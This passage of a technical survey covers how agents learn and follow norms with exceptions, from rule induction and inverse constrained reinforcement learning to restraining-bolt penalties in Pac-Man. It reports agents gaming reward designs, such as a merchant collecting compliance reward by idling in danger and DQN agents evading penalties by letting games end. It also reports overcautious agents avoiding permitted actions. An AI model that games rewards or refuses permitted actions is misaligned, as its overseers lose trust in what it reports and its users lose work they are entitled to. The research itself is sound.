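If many sets of rules fit the same cases, the shortest seems a reasonable choice, since it is easier to check and each of its rules has to explain more cases. Johnston and Governatori, in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain* (2003), report that finding the smallest defeasible theory is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A companion paper, *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases*, proves the hardness result using the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few items as possible so that every group in a collection contains at least one of them. Rivest notes that finding the shortest decision list is also NP-hard.

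Johnston and Governatori therefore wrote HeRO, a program that adds one rule at a time. For each position in the priority order, it searches for the rule that would most increase the number of cases the theory gets right. It can skip large parts of the search because adding conditions to a rule never increases the number of errors the rule corrects. If a rule corrects too few errors to beat the best rule found so far, its more specific versions can't beat that best rule either.

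On 125 Japanese credit applications, HeRO got 90% right with 8 rules and 97% with 16. An earlier program got 87% right with 46 rules. FOLD-R got 81% right on what appears to be the same data, but this result isn't directly comparable. Shakerin and colleagues tested FOLD-R on applications it had not learned from, while Johnston and Governatori define accuracy as the share of a data set that a theory gets right.

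Hardness results concern the worst case, and practical problems are often easier. According to *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026), some programs can now find provably optimal rule lists, and comparisons with these lists show that greedy methods often come close.

### The same cases, opposite defaults

A more serious difficulty than the cost of the search is that the same cases can fit theories with opposite defaults. Johnston and Governatori also ran HeRO on invented applications for a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. HeRO produced two theories, depending on how it settled ties:

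- The benefit is payable, with five exceptions, for example if the applicant is abroad or is not the patient's spouse.
- The benefit is not payable, except to a spouse who is old enough, not abroad and not too wealthy. This exception has one exception of its own.

Both theories were 99.8% accurate. But if an office knows nothing about an applicant, it pays under the first theory and refuses under the second. The data contain no evidence for either burden of proof. Both theories also left out the scheme's condition that applicants must have paid contributions in four of the last five years. On a second data set, designed so that each condition mattered separately, HeRO's accuracy fell to 82%.

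The ten crossings have the same ambiguity. Rivest's algorithm could just as well start with "if there is no obstacle, forbidden", continue with "if traffic is oncoming, forbidden", and end with "otherwise, permitted". This list gives the same verdicts, but permission is now the default. A learner therefore can't tell from labeled cases, or from demonstrations, what a repeal would change. It needs the text of the law or someone's explanation.

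### Starting from the written rule

One way to use the text is as the learner's starting point. This is possible in assumption-based argumentation (ABA), where an argument rests on explicit assumptions and an opponent attacks it by proving the contrary of one of them. Maurizio Proietti, Francesca Toni and colleagues developed ABA Learning, which adds to an existing set of rules and assumptions. The enlarged set must produce acceptable arguments for all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

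For the solid line, an engineer could start with the ban and let the program add the exceptions:

1. The written rule is "crossing is forbidden", on the assumption that the situation is normal.
2. Permitted crossings at obstacles contradict it. The program adds the rule that a situation with an obstacle is not normal, on the further assumption that the road is clear.
3. Forbidden crossings at obstacles contradict that rule in turn. The program adds that the road is not clear if traffic is oncoming.

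Here the law makes the ban the default, and the program can't replace it with a permission that fits the cases equally well.

Versions of the method differ in how many stable extensions must contain an argument for it to be accepted. *ABA Learning via ASP* (2023) uses cautious reasoning, which requires all of them, while *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (2024) uses brave reasoning, which requires at least one.

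The difference between cautious and brave learning matters when a police officer waves a driver into the path of a bus. The driver should cross in one extension and wait in another. If an instructor labels crossing as correct, a cautious learner has to find a rule that settles the conflict. A brave learner can leave it open, because one extension already matches the label. FOLD can't represent such a conflict, since the programs it learns always give exactly one answer. The cautious version seems more useful for a car that has to act, though a single label is weak evidence for a general ranking of police signals and buses.

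### Exception or error?

Any of these programs may receive a wrong label. To distinguish exceptions from errors, Shakerin and colleagues use an earlier principle from Srinivasan and colleagues that exceptions, unlike errors, follow a pattern. If FOLD finds no pattern in the cases that contradict a rule, it treats them as noise and lists individual examples. In one test, FOLD had learned that birds fly and was then given an example of a flying jet with no further information. It added a line stating that this particular jet flies.

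How strong must a pattern be? Suppose that obstacles are present in 10% of all situations, and that five crossings which contradict the ban all took place at one. If those crossings had nothing to do with obstacles, the probability of this pattern would be

0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

This is strong evidence if someone suspected obstacles beforehand. A program that searches for any feature the five crossings share has many chances to find a coincidence:

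| Conditions searched, each present in 10% of situations | Coincidences to expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

A program can easily reach the last row, because 450 features form about 101,000 pairs. Common features produce false patterns with even less searching. If a feature is present half the time, there is a 1 in 32 chance that five crossings will all share it by coincidence, so a program with 200 such features should expect about six false patterns.

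Rivest's paper includes a general form of this argument, which he takes from Blumer and colleagues. If a program chooses from H possible rules, the probability that any rule with an error rate above ε fits m random examples is at most

H × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The evidence for a rule weakens in proportion to the number of candidates but strengthens exponentially with the number of examples. A program with 10 candidates needs 51 examples to be 95% sure that a rule that fits them all is wrong at most 10% of the time, and one with 100,000 candidates needs 138. In the obstacle example, five more crossings, all at obstacles, would bring the figure in the last row of the table back to 1 in 100,000.

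These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Five drivers who pass the same van within an hour, each following the car in front, are closer to one case than to five. The calculations also rule out only chance as an explanation for a pattern. If drivers often cross the line late at night because nobody is watching, their crossings follow a clear pattern, but the law has no exception for driving at night. An instructor's verdicts are better evidence here than the drivers' behavior, provided the instructor doesn't share the habit.

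FOLD itself does not run such a test. Shakerin and colleagues prove that its rules fit every training example, so they also fit every wrong label. If a mislabeled example has a feature that no other example has, FOLD will turn it into an exception. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) notes that FOLD-R++ can prune unnecessary rules and exceptions to avoid this. But pruning may also remove a real exception that came up only once, because it looks exactly like an error.

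### Duties, and the words to describe them

GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson, applies ILP to ethical dilemmas. It is based on W. D. Ross's view that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, which can conflict and have no fixed order of importance. As Alcaraz and colleagues describe it, experts first decide which features of a situation are ethically relevant and then say which action is right in particular dilemmas. GenEth uses these judgments to derive principles about the relative importance of the features. In earlier work on medical dilemmas, the Andersons' program learned that a care worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit.

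GenEth thus learns how the priority among duties depends on circumstances, rather than a fixed ranking. But the experts choose the duties and describe each dilemma in terms of them. If they leave one out, the program can't infer it from their verdicts. It can only find the best principle the remaining duties allow, or fail to find one.

All the methods in this section depend on a supplied vocabulary, and they can mistake a genuine exception for an error if that vocabulary has no feature that describes it. If the column for oncoming traffic is removed from the ten crossings, for example, FOLD still learns that obstacles matter and still finds that the instructor forbade two crossings at obstacles. One was in the rain and the other was not, so no remaining feature separates them from the permitted crossings, and FOLD treats the inconsistency as noise.

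Adding every conceivable feature would solve this problem but bring back the false patterns, since each new feature is another chance for a coincidence. Inventing predicates doesn't solve it, because an invented predicate such as FOLD's ab0 only names a combination of existing features. A person can sometimes supply the missing feature. With ripple-down rules, an instructor who sees that none of the listed differences explains the verdict can add "oncoming traffic" to the list. With FOLD, an engineer can start looking for the missing feature in the cases that the program had to list one by one.

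## Agents that learn norms from demonstrations and corrections

FOLD and similar programs learn from cases that somebody has already judged. An agent that only watches traffic has no such judgments to learn from, and recordings of careful drivers contain few or no forbidden actions. Some systems therefore infer which actions the drivers avoided. Others rely on people to state the norm or to object when the agent breaks it. The evidence a system uses limits what it can learn about exceptions.

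### Rules from what drivers avoid

Rule induction needs forbidden examples, and Scobee and Sastry's method can supply them by inference. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, combine the two in a loop:

1. Calculate how an agent that knew none of the norms would behave.
2. Among the actions no demonstrator ever took, find the one this agent would take most often, and mark it as forbidden.
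3. Search for logical rules that exclude the forbidden actions and allow all the demonstrated ones.
4. Forbid everything the rules exclude, and start again.

If step 2 marks one position beside the road, step 3 may produce the rule "do not leave the road", and step 4 then forbids every position off the road. People still have to supply the vocabulary, such as "on the road" and "before a junction", and limit the kinds of rule the program considers.

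In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the program learned that a larger disk must not lie on a smaller one. It then learned traffic rules from simulations of two intersections. For the intersection with traffic lights, it produced 13 rules about staying on the road and stopping at red lights. For the one without, it produced seven, including one that requires a car to stand still when another approaches from the right.

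Baert (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior*, compares agents with and without these rules. The table gives the probability that an agent broke at least one traffic rule.

| Agent | Traffic lights: during training | Traffic lights: afterward | Priority to the right: during training | Priority to the right: afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
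| No prior knowledge | 32% | 3.6% | 13% | 0.43% |
| Individual forbidden actions | 25% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.36% |
| Learned rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two agents had the same number of rounds of constraint inference, so the difference between them comes from generalizing single actions to rules. The rules also transferred to a third intersection that combined the other two. One agent started there with only the rules from the intersection without lights, so it had no rule about red lights. It still broke a rule 0.4% of the time during training, compared with 22% for an agent with no rules.

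These results require enough demonstrations. If the light happened to be green whenever a recorded car arrived, the program could conclude that a car must never be in front of a red light, even if it has stopped. More recordings correct this mistake.

An exception that appears later is harder to handle. The program assumes that no demonstration breaks a norm, and it turns every rule into an absolute ban. Suppose it has learned never to leave the road, and a new recording shows a careful driver steering onto the grass to avoid a pothole. The recording contradicts the rule, and the agent can't add the exception to it. An engineer could run the program again on all the recordings, and it might find the rule "do not leave the road unless there is a pothole", provided "pothole" is in the vocabulary.

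A related method tolerates some contradictory demonstrations. Baert, Leroux and Simoens, in *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, train one neural network to recognize the places demonstrators visit. The program then treats places that are attractive but unfamiliar as probably forbidden, and a second network, which people can read as a logical formula, learns to describe them. In a simple navigation task, they let some of the demonstrators ignore the forbidden area:

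| Demonstrators who ignored the constraint | Overlap of learned and true forbidden areas (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues consider the method effective with up to 20% violators, which seems generous given how far the overlap has fallen by then. This robustness is also a drawback for learning exceptions. If a tenth of the drivers leave the road because of potholes, a method that works well with 10% violators will treat the exception as noise and learn almost the same ban as before.

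### Larger penalties for later rules

Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, try to let an agent revise its rules without starting over. Their system also alternates between training an agent and inducing rules, but it replaces absolute bans with penalties:

1. A neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.
2. The program picks an action that the network prefers but that never occurs in the demonstrations.
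3. ACUITY, an inductive logic programming system, generalizes this action to a rule.
4. The program subtracts a penalty from the reward for every action the rule covers. Newer rules have larger penalties.
5. The network trains again with the new penalties, and the process repeats.

In simulated traffic, Symplex learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on a red light. Deane and Ray then added demonstrations on a 10-by-10 grid with a pothole in the road. An agent with an absolute ban on leaving the road could not get past the pothole. Symplex learned a further rule that, just before a pothole, any action other than steering around it is invalid. Breaking this rule carried a larger penalty than leaving the road, so the agent left the road, passed the pothole and drove on to its goal.

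A longer paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025), reports that the approach was more efficient and accurate than existing methods in simulated traffic. The comparison covered hard constraints, and Deane and Ray demonstrated defeasible norms separately, so it is not evidence that Symplex learns exceptions better than those methods.

### Has the agent learned an exception?

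The agent gets around the pothole, but Deane and Ray state that leaving the road there still carries its penalty. The new rule outweighs the old rule without suspending it, which can lead to different behavior than suspending it would.

Suppose each move that ends off the road costs 5, and breaking the pothole rule costs 8. On a grid with a road one square wide, the agent needs three off-road moves to get around the pothole: one to the side and two forward. The fourth move takes it back onto the road. The penalties are then:

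- Around the pothole: 3 × 5 = 15
- Through the pothole: 8

The agent drives through the pothole, although the newer rule has the larger penalty. To prevent this, the newer rule's penalty must be greater than 15 plus the cost of the two extra moves. A longer pothole requires a larger penalty, so a penalty that works for one pothole may be too small for another. The penalties in Deane and Ray's demonstration were evidently large enough for the case they showed.

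Even with a very large penalty for the pothole, the old penalty for going on the grass can distort the agent's choice of route. Suppose another road avoids the pothole but adds a penalty of 10 for travel time. The agent takes that road, because going around the pothole on the grass would add 15. If the pothole had suspended the rule against going on the grass, going around it would have added only the penalty for the extra moves, and the agent would have done that instead.

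The remaining penalty also matters if another duty depends on it. If drivers must report leaving the road unlawfully, a program that treats every penalty as a violation will report the driver who avoided the pothole. The program should have cancelled the duty to stay on the road instead of treating it as outweighed. Keeping the penalty is better only if the driver still owes something, for example to the owner of the grass.

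The new rule also imposes a duty rather than granting a permission. A solid-line rule of the same form would penalize waiting behind a van, which Rule 2 allows.

The order of learning causes separate problems. Newer rules get larger penalties, which sets the right priorities if the agent learns a general rule before its exception. This will often happen, because exceptions tend to concern rarer situations. But suppose the agent first watches a busy road and learns not to pull out in front of oncoming traffic, then watches drivers pass parked vans on a quiet road and learns to pull out when behind an obstacle. If it later meets a parked van and an oncoming bus together, it will follow the newer rule and pull out in front of the bus. A demonstration with both vehicles could prevent this by leading the program to add a clear road to the newer rule's condition. Without one, the agent's choice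 depends on which road it watched first.

Lawyers also sometimes prefer the later rule, meaning the one lawmakers enacted later. The order in which an agent learns rules has no such authority. Step 2 picks actions that the current network favors, so the order depends partly on which violations the network favors most. The agent could learn a minor parking rule last and give it a larger penalty than the rule about red lights.

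People can avoid some of these problems by intervening when ACUITY proposes a rule. In the pothole example, Deane and Ray suggest that a person could reject "stay on the road" and direct the search toward rules that mention potholes. The resulting rule might not cover leaving the road at a pothole, so no penalty would remain for doing so. Deane's *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* reports that such guidance led to more accurate rules in less time in the game Pacman. A user study found that these improvements carried over to real users.

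### When every habit becomes a duty

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a program that learns obligations and permissions directly. It treats an action as obligatory in a state if every demonstrator who reached that state took it. If demonstrators took different actions there, each of those actions is permitted. Actions that no demonstrator took are forbidden, unless the agent has instructions or evidence to the contrary.

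Suppose some drivers behind a van cross the line and others wait. The program correctly infers that crossing and waiting are both permitted. If all of them cross, it infers that crossing is obligatory, although they may all have crossed because they were in a hurry.

Scheutz and Little tested the program in a simulated supermarket. The demonstrators were agents trained with a penalty for each norm violation. From 1,000 of their trips to the shopping baskets, the program derived an obligatory action for 278 (about 80%) of the 349 positions where an agent had to choose an action. An agent limited to obligatory and permitted actions completed nearly every trip from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 practice rounds to do well.

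The limited agent also broke no norms during or after training, because every action in the simulation succeeds and the agent does only what a law-abiding demonstrator has done in the same position. Breaking no norms during training is an advantage for a robot that has to learn among people. But most of the 278 "obligations" are just steps toward the baskets, and no norm requires a shopper in the third aisle to walk north. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the agent treats as obligatory may only be the best one available, and that an action nobody took may be inefficient rather than forbidden.

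A second algorithm looks for more general duties. It compares complete shopping trips, finds the places they have in common, and records what changed between each of these places and the next. It inferred from two trips that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay, and go to the exit.

One of the 12 norms the simulation monitors forbids leaving with unpaid food. The program inferred a similar duty to pay, but without conditions. A shopper who can't find anything and leaves empty-handed has done nothing wrong but would violate both this duty and the inferred duty to fill a basket. The demonstrations include no such shopper, so they give the program no evidence that the duty to pay depends on taking something.

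The program also can't guide a robot that has slipped into a position no demonstrator visited, because the robot has no observed action to copy. Scheutz and Little plan to address this, and suggest that the more general duties or a pretrained model could help the robot recover. The gap is unavoidable for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply after a violation, when the demonstrators never commit one. For example, drivers who never cross the line unlawfully never show what to do after an unlawful crossing.

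### Normal and normative

These mistakes come from treating what is normal as normative. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) defines a norm as an evaluative judgment of a behavior, possibly in a context. Other concepts only describe what happens. For example, "Drivers here turn on the radio" doesn't imply that anyone should, however many drivers do it.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can also confuse the two. Suppose the known reward is a short travel time, and every demonstrator listens to the radio. Silence doesn't slow the car down, so the maximum-entropy model assigns silence a probability of about one half on each trip. If "radio off" is one of the candidate constraints, banning it raises the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69, per demonstration. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, far below this gain, so their method would infer that driving in silence is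 forbidden. An engineer can prevent this by adding the pleasure of music to the reward, but must first recognize that the demonstrators listen for pleasure.

An agent can still learn a good deal from watching behavior that nobody reacts to. If the demonstrators are known to obey the norms, the agent can infer that whatever they do is acceptable in those circumstances. If they give up something they want, the reason might be a norm, a danger or a courtesy. To tell which, the agent needs to know how people would react if the demonstrators didn't give it up. A honk, a fine or an apology is therefore better evidence of a norm than another hundred trips in which nobody reacts.

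Olson's agents learn from what people say about conduct, such as "You should not eat in the library." They first turn each sentence into a structured norm with a behavior, a context and a verdict, a step Olson tested on 105 sentences. The calculus that Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus developed then resolves conflicts between statements by the same speaker.

To work out what a whole population believes, Olson uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disbelief. Suppose a witness who is 60% reliable tells the agent that crossing is forbidden. The theory assigns 0.6 to "forbidden" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, without counting it as evidence for "permitted". If a second, independent witness of the same reliability agrees, the standard rule for combining evidence gives

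belief in "forbidden" = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

and leaves 0.16 uncommitted. (Olson uses a modified version of this rule.) A flat constraint function has no equivalent of the uncommitted share, so it can't distinguish a permission that people have confirmed from a question that nobody has discussed.

The norms people state can also be wrong. Under Olson's definition, moral norms may conflict with those of a particular society and need not exist in anyone's mind or behavior. If everyone in a town agrees that cyclists deserve no room on the road, an agent shouldn't act on this norm just because it has learned it accurately. Olson therefore adds a moral reasoner that evaluates norms before the agent adopts them. This protects the agent from bad teachers, but the principles it uses to evaluate norms have to come from somewhere other than those teachers.

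### Corrections that come with a reason

A correction is a judgment about something the agent has just done, and it can include the reason, as a court's decision does. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that learns from such corrections, and represented its rules in Horty's default logic.

One paper describes a small world in which a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot runs into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person into the water.

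At first, the robot may drive past a drowning person because it has no rule about what to do. A "moral judge" objects that it should have rescued the person because they were in the water. The robot then adds the default rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them". Another correction can teach it to wait if someone is on the bridge. If both rules apply and the robot can't follow both, a correction can establish which has priority.

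A filter then enforces the rules at every step:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts and finds the rules they trigger.
2. It checks whether any single next move is compatible with all the resulting duties. If none is, the duties conflict.
3. It uses the priorities to work out which duties are binding.
4. It removes every move that does not fit those duties, and the robot chooses among the rest.

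Suppose someone is drowning on the far side and another person is blocking the bridge. If rescuing has priority, the filter no longer lets the robot wait. If neither rule has priority, the filter picks one of the acceptable sets of duties at random. This keeps the robot from freezing, but it also means that a car between a police officer and a bus would act on a random choice. The designers also have to specify in advance which moves count as starting a rescue.

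In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version. A safety filter prevents the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and a separately trained neural network carries out rescues. In the experiments, the robot acquired reasons from feedback and acted on the duties it derived from them. Dargasz also compared this version with a popular alternative that trains an agent on separate rewards for morality and for the task, and ran tests with random events and on a larger map.

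Dargasz calls the initial results promising but reports limitations in the design and implementation. The judge in these experiments was a program that followed rules, so they show that the robot can learn from consistent feedback in a vocabulary it shares with the judge. Human judges may disagree, give the wrong reason or mention a fact the robot has no label for.

### How far corrections can go

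In the solid-line example, a judge can supply the priorities that Symplex derives from the order in which it learns rules. The robot then reaches the right verdict when there is both a van and a bus, regardless of which it learned about first. The van's presence also overrides the rule about the line, so crossing it no longer carries a penalty.

The agent still has no separate kind of rule for permissions. As in Symplex, the rule about the van would be a duty to cross, even though a judge who says "you could have crossed" means something different from one who says "you should have crossed".

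Each rule also depends on a single fact. If rescuing someone has priority over waiting, it has priority no matter how many people are on the bridge, unless an engineer adds a label such as "crowd". The reason model of precedent can compare combinations of factors, so it could represent this case without a new label.

Dargasz argues that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge to rescue another person may be reasoning soundly and acting justifiably. This is hard to accept without knowing whether the robot can then save both people, because if it can't, it has only exchanged one victim for another. The priority between the two rules doesn't depend on whether it can save both, and Dargasz discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes another reason-based architecture and also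 cites Horty's work.

Corrections also have a practical drawback. In the bridge world, the robot learns to rescue people only after it has let someone drown. That is acceptable in a simulation, but on a real road a learner would need a supervisor who can intervene before the mistake, or a set of basic rules to start with. Demonstrations could supply some of those rules, and corrections could then establish the exceptions and priorities that demonstrations don't reveal.

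| System | Evidence | Learned structure | Demonstrated scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baert and colleagues, logical constraints | Demonstrations that break no norm | Absolute rules, with no priorities | A three-disk puzzle and three simulated intersections |
| Deane and Ray, Symplex | Demonstrations, with optional guidance from a person | Rules with larger penalties the later the agent learns them | Simulated traffic, one pothole scenario and Pacman |
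| Scheutz and Little | Demonstrations that break no norm | Obligatory, permitted and forbidden actions for each position, plus a few general duties | A supermarket with 437 positions; general duties from two shopping trips |
| Olson | Statements about what people should or may do | Norms with contexts, and degrees of belief about what a population accepts | A language test with 105 sentences, plus two other evaluations |
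| Dargasz, based on the design by Baum and colleagues | Corrections that name a duty and its reason | Default rules with priorities | Simulated bridge worlds with two main duties and a programmed judge |

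## Penalties and supervisors that make agents follow such norms

An agent must still act on its rules, exceptions and priorities, whether it learned them or an engineer wrote them. It can check each move against the rules, as the filter in the bridge world does. Engineers can also turn the rules into penalties and let the agent learn from those. Penalties suit reinforcement learning, which already maximizes total reward, but the total may not show whether the agent broke a norm or used an exception to it.

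### Checking each move

A group at TU Wien in Vienna built the normative supervisor, a program that stands between an already trained agent and its actions. At each step, it does the following:

1. Translate the situation into facts and combine them with the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic.
2. Have a theorem prover derive which actions are forbidden, and remove them.
3. If any actions are left, let the agent take the one it expects to earn the most.
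4. If none are left, compare how many norms each action would follow and break, and keep only the least bad ones.

The group tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Special pellets make the ghosts edible for a while. An agent trained for a high score ate 1.74 ghosts per game. When the supervisor enforced a "vegan" norm against eating ghosts, this fell to 0.04, and the agent still won about 91% of its games. Nearly all the remaining violations happened when there was an edible ghost close by in every direction the agent could move.

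The supervisor doesn't plan ahead. If a car's route leads down a one-way street to a private road, the supervisor intervenes only at the end of the street, where the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. In another Pac-Man test, the group prohibited the agent from eating the special pellets. The agent could still have won every game but won only 14% of them, partly because it sometimes stood still when the supervisor blocked its preferred move.

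### Counting violations

The group therefore moved the norms into training, where the agent lost a point whenever its action broke any norm. The agent learned to plan ahead, but it treated all violations alike. For example, a car that has unlawfully crossed the solid line is still over it at the next step, so it loses a point whether it is turning back or staying there.

Counting violations separates these cases, because turning back breaks only Rule 1, the ban on crossing, while staying also breaks Rule 4, the duty to return at once. The agent first minimizes the number of steps at which it expects to break a norm, then chooses the action with the fewest violations, and only then considers its reward. In one version of the Merchant game, it entered a dangerous area it could have avoided, because the alternative route led through two more.

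Running the prover at every step is slow, so the group used it to fill in a table of violation counts before training, which reduced training time by more than 99%. But counting gives every violation the same weight, so parking illegally counts as much as hitting a pedestrian.

### A penalty for each norm

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts a method called the restraining bolt and gives each norm its own penalty. It specifies how an agent can violate each norm and builds an automaton to detect violations.

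For Rule 4, the automaton stays in its starting state until the car crosses unlawfully. If the car is back in its lane at the next step, the automaton returns to its starting state. Otherwise it reaches a violation state, the program subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward, and the automaton resets. Without this reset, the agent would keep losing points whatever it did and would have no reason to avoid a second violation.

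Suppose the penalty is 5 points for an unlawful crossing and 20 for failing to return at once. The table compares the total penalty with two hard constraints from earlier: full compliance, which allows no violations, and weak compliance, which requires the driver to make up for each one.

| Conduct | Total | Full compliance | Weak compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never crosses | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Crosses once and returns at once | −5 | No | Yes |
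| Crosses twice and returns at once both times | −10 | No | Yes |
| Crosses once and stays | −25 | No | No |

The total ranks all four correctly, whereas each hard constraint only divides them into two groups. In the Merchant game, separate penalties likewise made the agent give up its goods in the dangerous area it had to enter and avoid the other dangerous area.

A large enough reward can outweigh these penalties, as it can learned ones. If crossing saves time worth 8 points, the car will cross and return. The penalties also determine how violations compare with each other. In this example, five crossings with a prompt return are as bad as one without.

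### Why rewards for compliance backfire

The original restraining bolt, by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues, rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. If the norm is conditional, the agent can collect this reward by doing nothing, because a formula such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood" is true wherever there is no tree.

Neufeld and colleagues work through a small example. A merchant earns 50 points for collecting a resource and 100 for delivering it. Points lose 10% of their value with each step of delay (γ = 0.9), and the merchant receives r points for every step at which it doesn't break the norm. It has three options:

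- Obey the norm and deliver only ore.
- Break the norm and deliver both ore and wood.
- Stay in a dangerous area, collecting r points per step, until its injuries end the game after 15 attempts to escape.

Obeying is better than taking the wood only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.1

and better than staying in danger only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 60.0

No value of r satisfies both conditions. If the merchant instead receives a penalty for taking wood, any penalty above 103.1 works, because waiting earns nothing.

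### Permissions as refunds

A permission enters the restraining bolt as a reward that cancels the penalty. The rules about the solid line could have these values, with a large penalty for crossing into oncoming traffic:

| Obstacle? | Oncoming? | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Total for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| No | Yes | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Yes | No | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
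| Yes | Yes | −5 | +5 | −50 | −50 |

A driver who lawfully passes a van incurs no penalty, but in Symplex the penalty for leaving the road applied even when a pothole justified doing so.

But the refund cancels only the penalty and leaves the norm in force. If Rule 4's automaton reacts to every crossing, the lawful driver gets back the 5 points and then loses 20 for not returning at once, so the engineer has to write the exception into Rule 4 as well. And if lawmakers abolish Rule 1 but the engineer forgets to delete Rule 2's refund, the car will earn 5 points each time it crosses the line to pass a van.

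### Calculating penalties from a ranking

The 2024 version relied on trial and error to find suitable penalties. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) presents an ordered version, in which people rank the norms and a program calculates the penalties. MORL (multi-objective reinforcement learning) keeps a separate score for each goal, here one for each norm and one for the task.

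The program first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find penalties that make the policy required by the ranking the best one. Suppose one route obeys the solid line but misses a deadline, while another crosses the line once, meets the deadline and earns 10 more points. If the line has priority, the penalty for crossing it must exceed the penalty for missing the deadline by more than 10 points. Every alternative policy adds a similar condition.

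These penalties guarantee that an agent violates the norms as little as possible, in order of priority, if it learns the best policy. In one test, the agent had to reach a market by a deadline and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. It entered one such area because there was no other way to the market, but avoided the next one, even though crossing it would have earned more.

The calculation needs a great deal of memory. For two norms in a fairly small environment, it took up to 256 gigabytes.

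### Pac-Man under six sets of norms

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) replaces the calculation with a search. It combines restraining bolts with two common ways of training neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly.

Their version of Pac-Man has a small maze with 55 ordinary pellets, two special pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. The agent gains 10 points for a pellet, 200 for a ghost and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point per step and 500 if a ghost catches it. The six sets of norms combine four components:

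- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- A permission to eat the blue ghost, which turns "vegan" into "vegetarian".
- Hungry: eat a ghost before the score reaches 100.
- Pause: after eating a ghost, stand still for a turn. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

For each set, the search covered 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 agents with each method and tested each agent on 10,000 games.

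| Norms | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game, DQN | Same, PPO | Games that broke "hungry", DQN | Same, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ghosts counted as if "vegan" applied) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 65% | 73% |
| Vegan | 0.009 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Hungry | – | – | 12% | 5.6% |
| Hungry and vegan | 0.09 | 1.03 | 41% | 3.6% |
| Hungry and vegetarian | 0.21 | 0.40 | 17% | 4.8% |
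| Hungry, vegan and pause | 0.86 | 1.10 | 12% | 3.3% |

"Hungry" and "vegan" conflict, and "hungry" has priority, so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost per game. The PPO agent came close, breaking "hungry" in about 4% of games and eating 1.03 ghosts on average.

DQN broke "hungry" in about 41% of games but ate a ghost in at most 9%. In the other half, it did neither and so avoided both penalties, which is possible only if the game ended before the score reached 100. It won only 18% of its games and averaged 44 points, compared with PPO's 909. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the search had chosen these penalties for PPO, but DQN had also done much worse than PPO in the preliminary tests.

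PPO had a lower violation rate than DQN under the vegetarian norms, but it used the permission to eat blue ghosts only 0.73 times per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN. PPO's agents probably had trouble telling the ghosts apart and avoided both. They lost about 250 points per game as a result. As with the overcautious robots in constraint learning, a count of violations does not include this loss.

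Both methods learned the contrary-to-duty obligation almost perfectly. DQN always paused after eating a ghost, and PPO failed to do so about three times in 1,000 games.

DQN also learned the simpler norms from images of the game. It ate twice as many forbidden orange ghosts as it did when given a prepared description of the game, because edible ghosts turn pale and their colors are hard to distinguish. It failed to learn the conflicting norms from images because the penalty for missing the "hungry" deadline came too long after the moves that caused it.

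### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues also argue against strict priorities, which have the same problem as a strict ranking of values. A self-driving car that always puts avoiding collisions first should never leave the garage. With a finite penalty for collisions, the car can leave when the trip is worth the risk. If a trip is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the car leaves unless the penalty is more than 10 million points.

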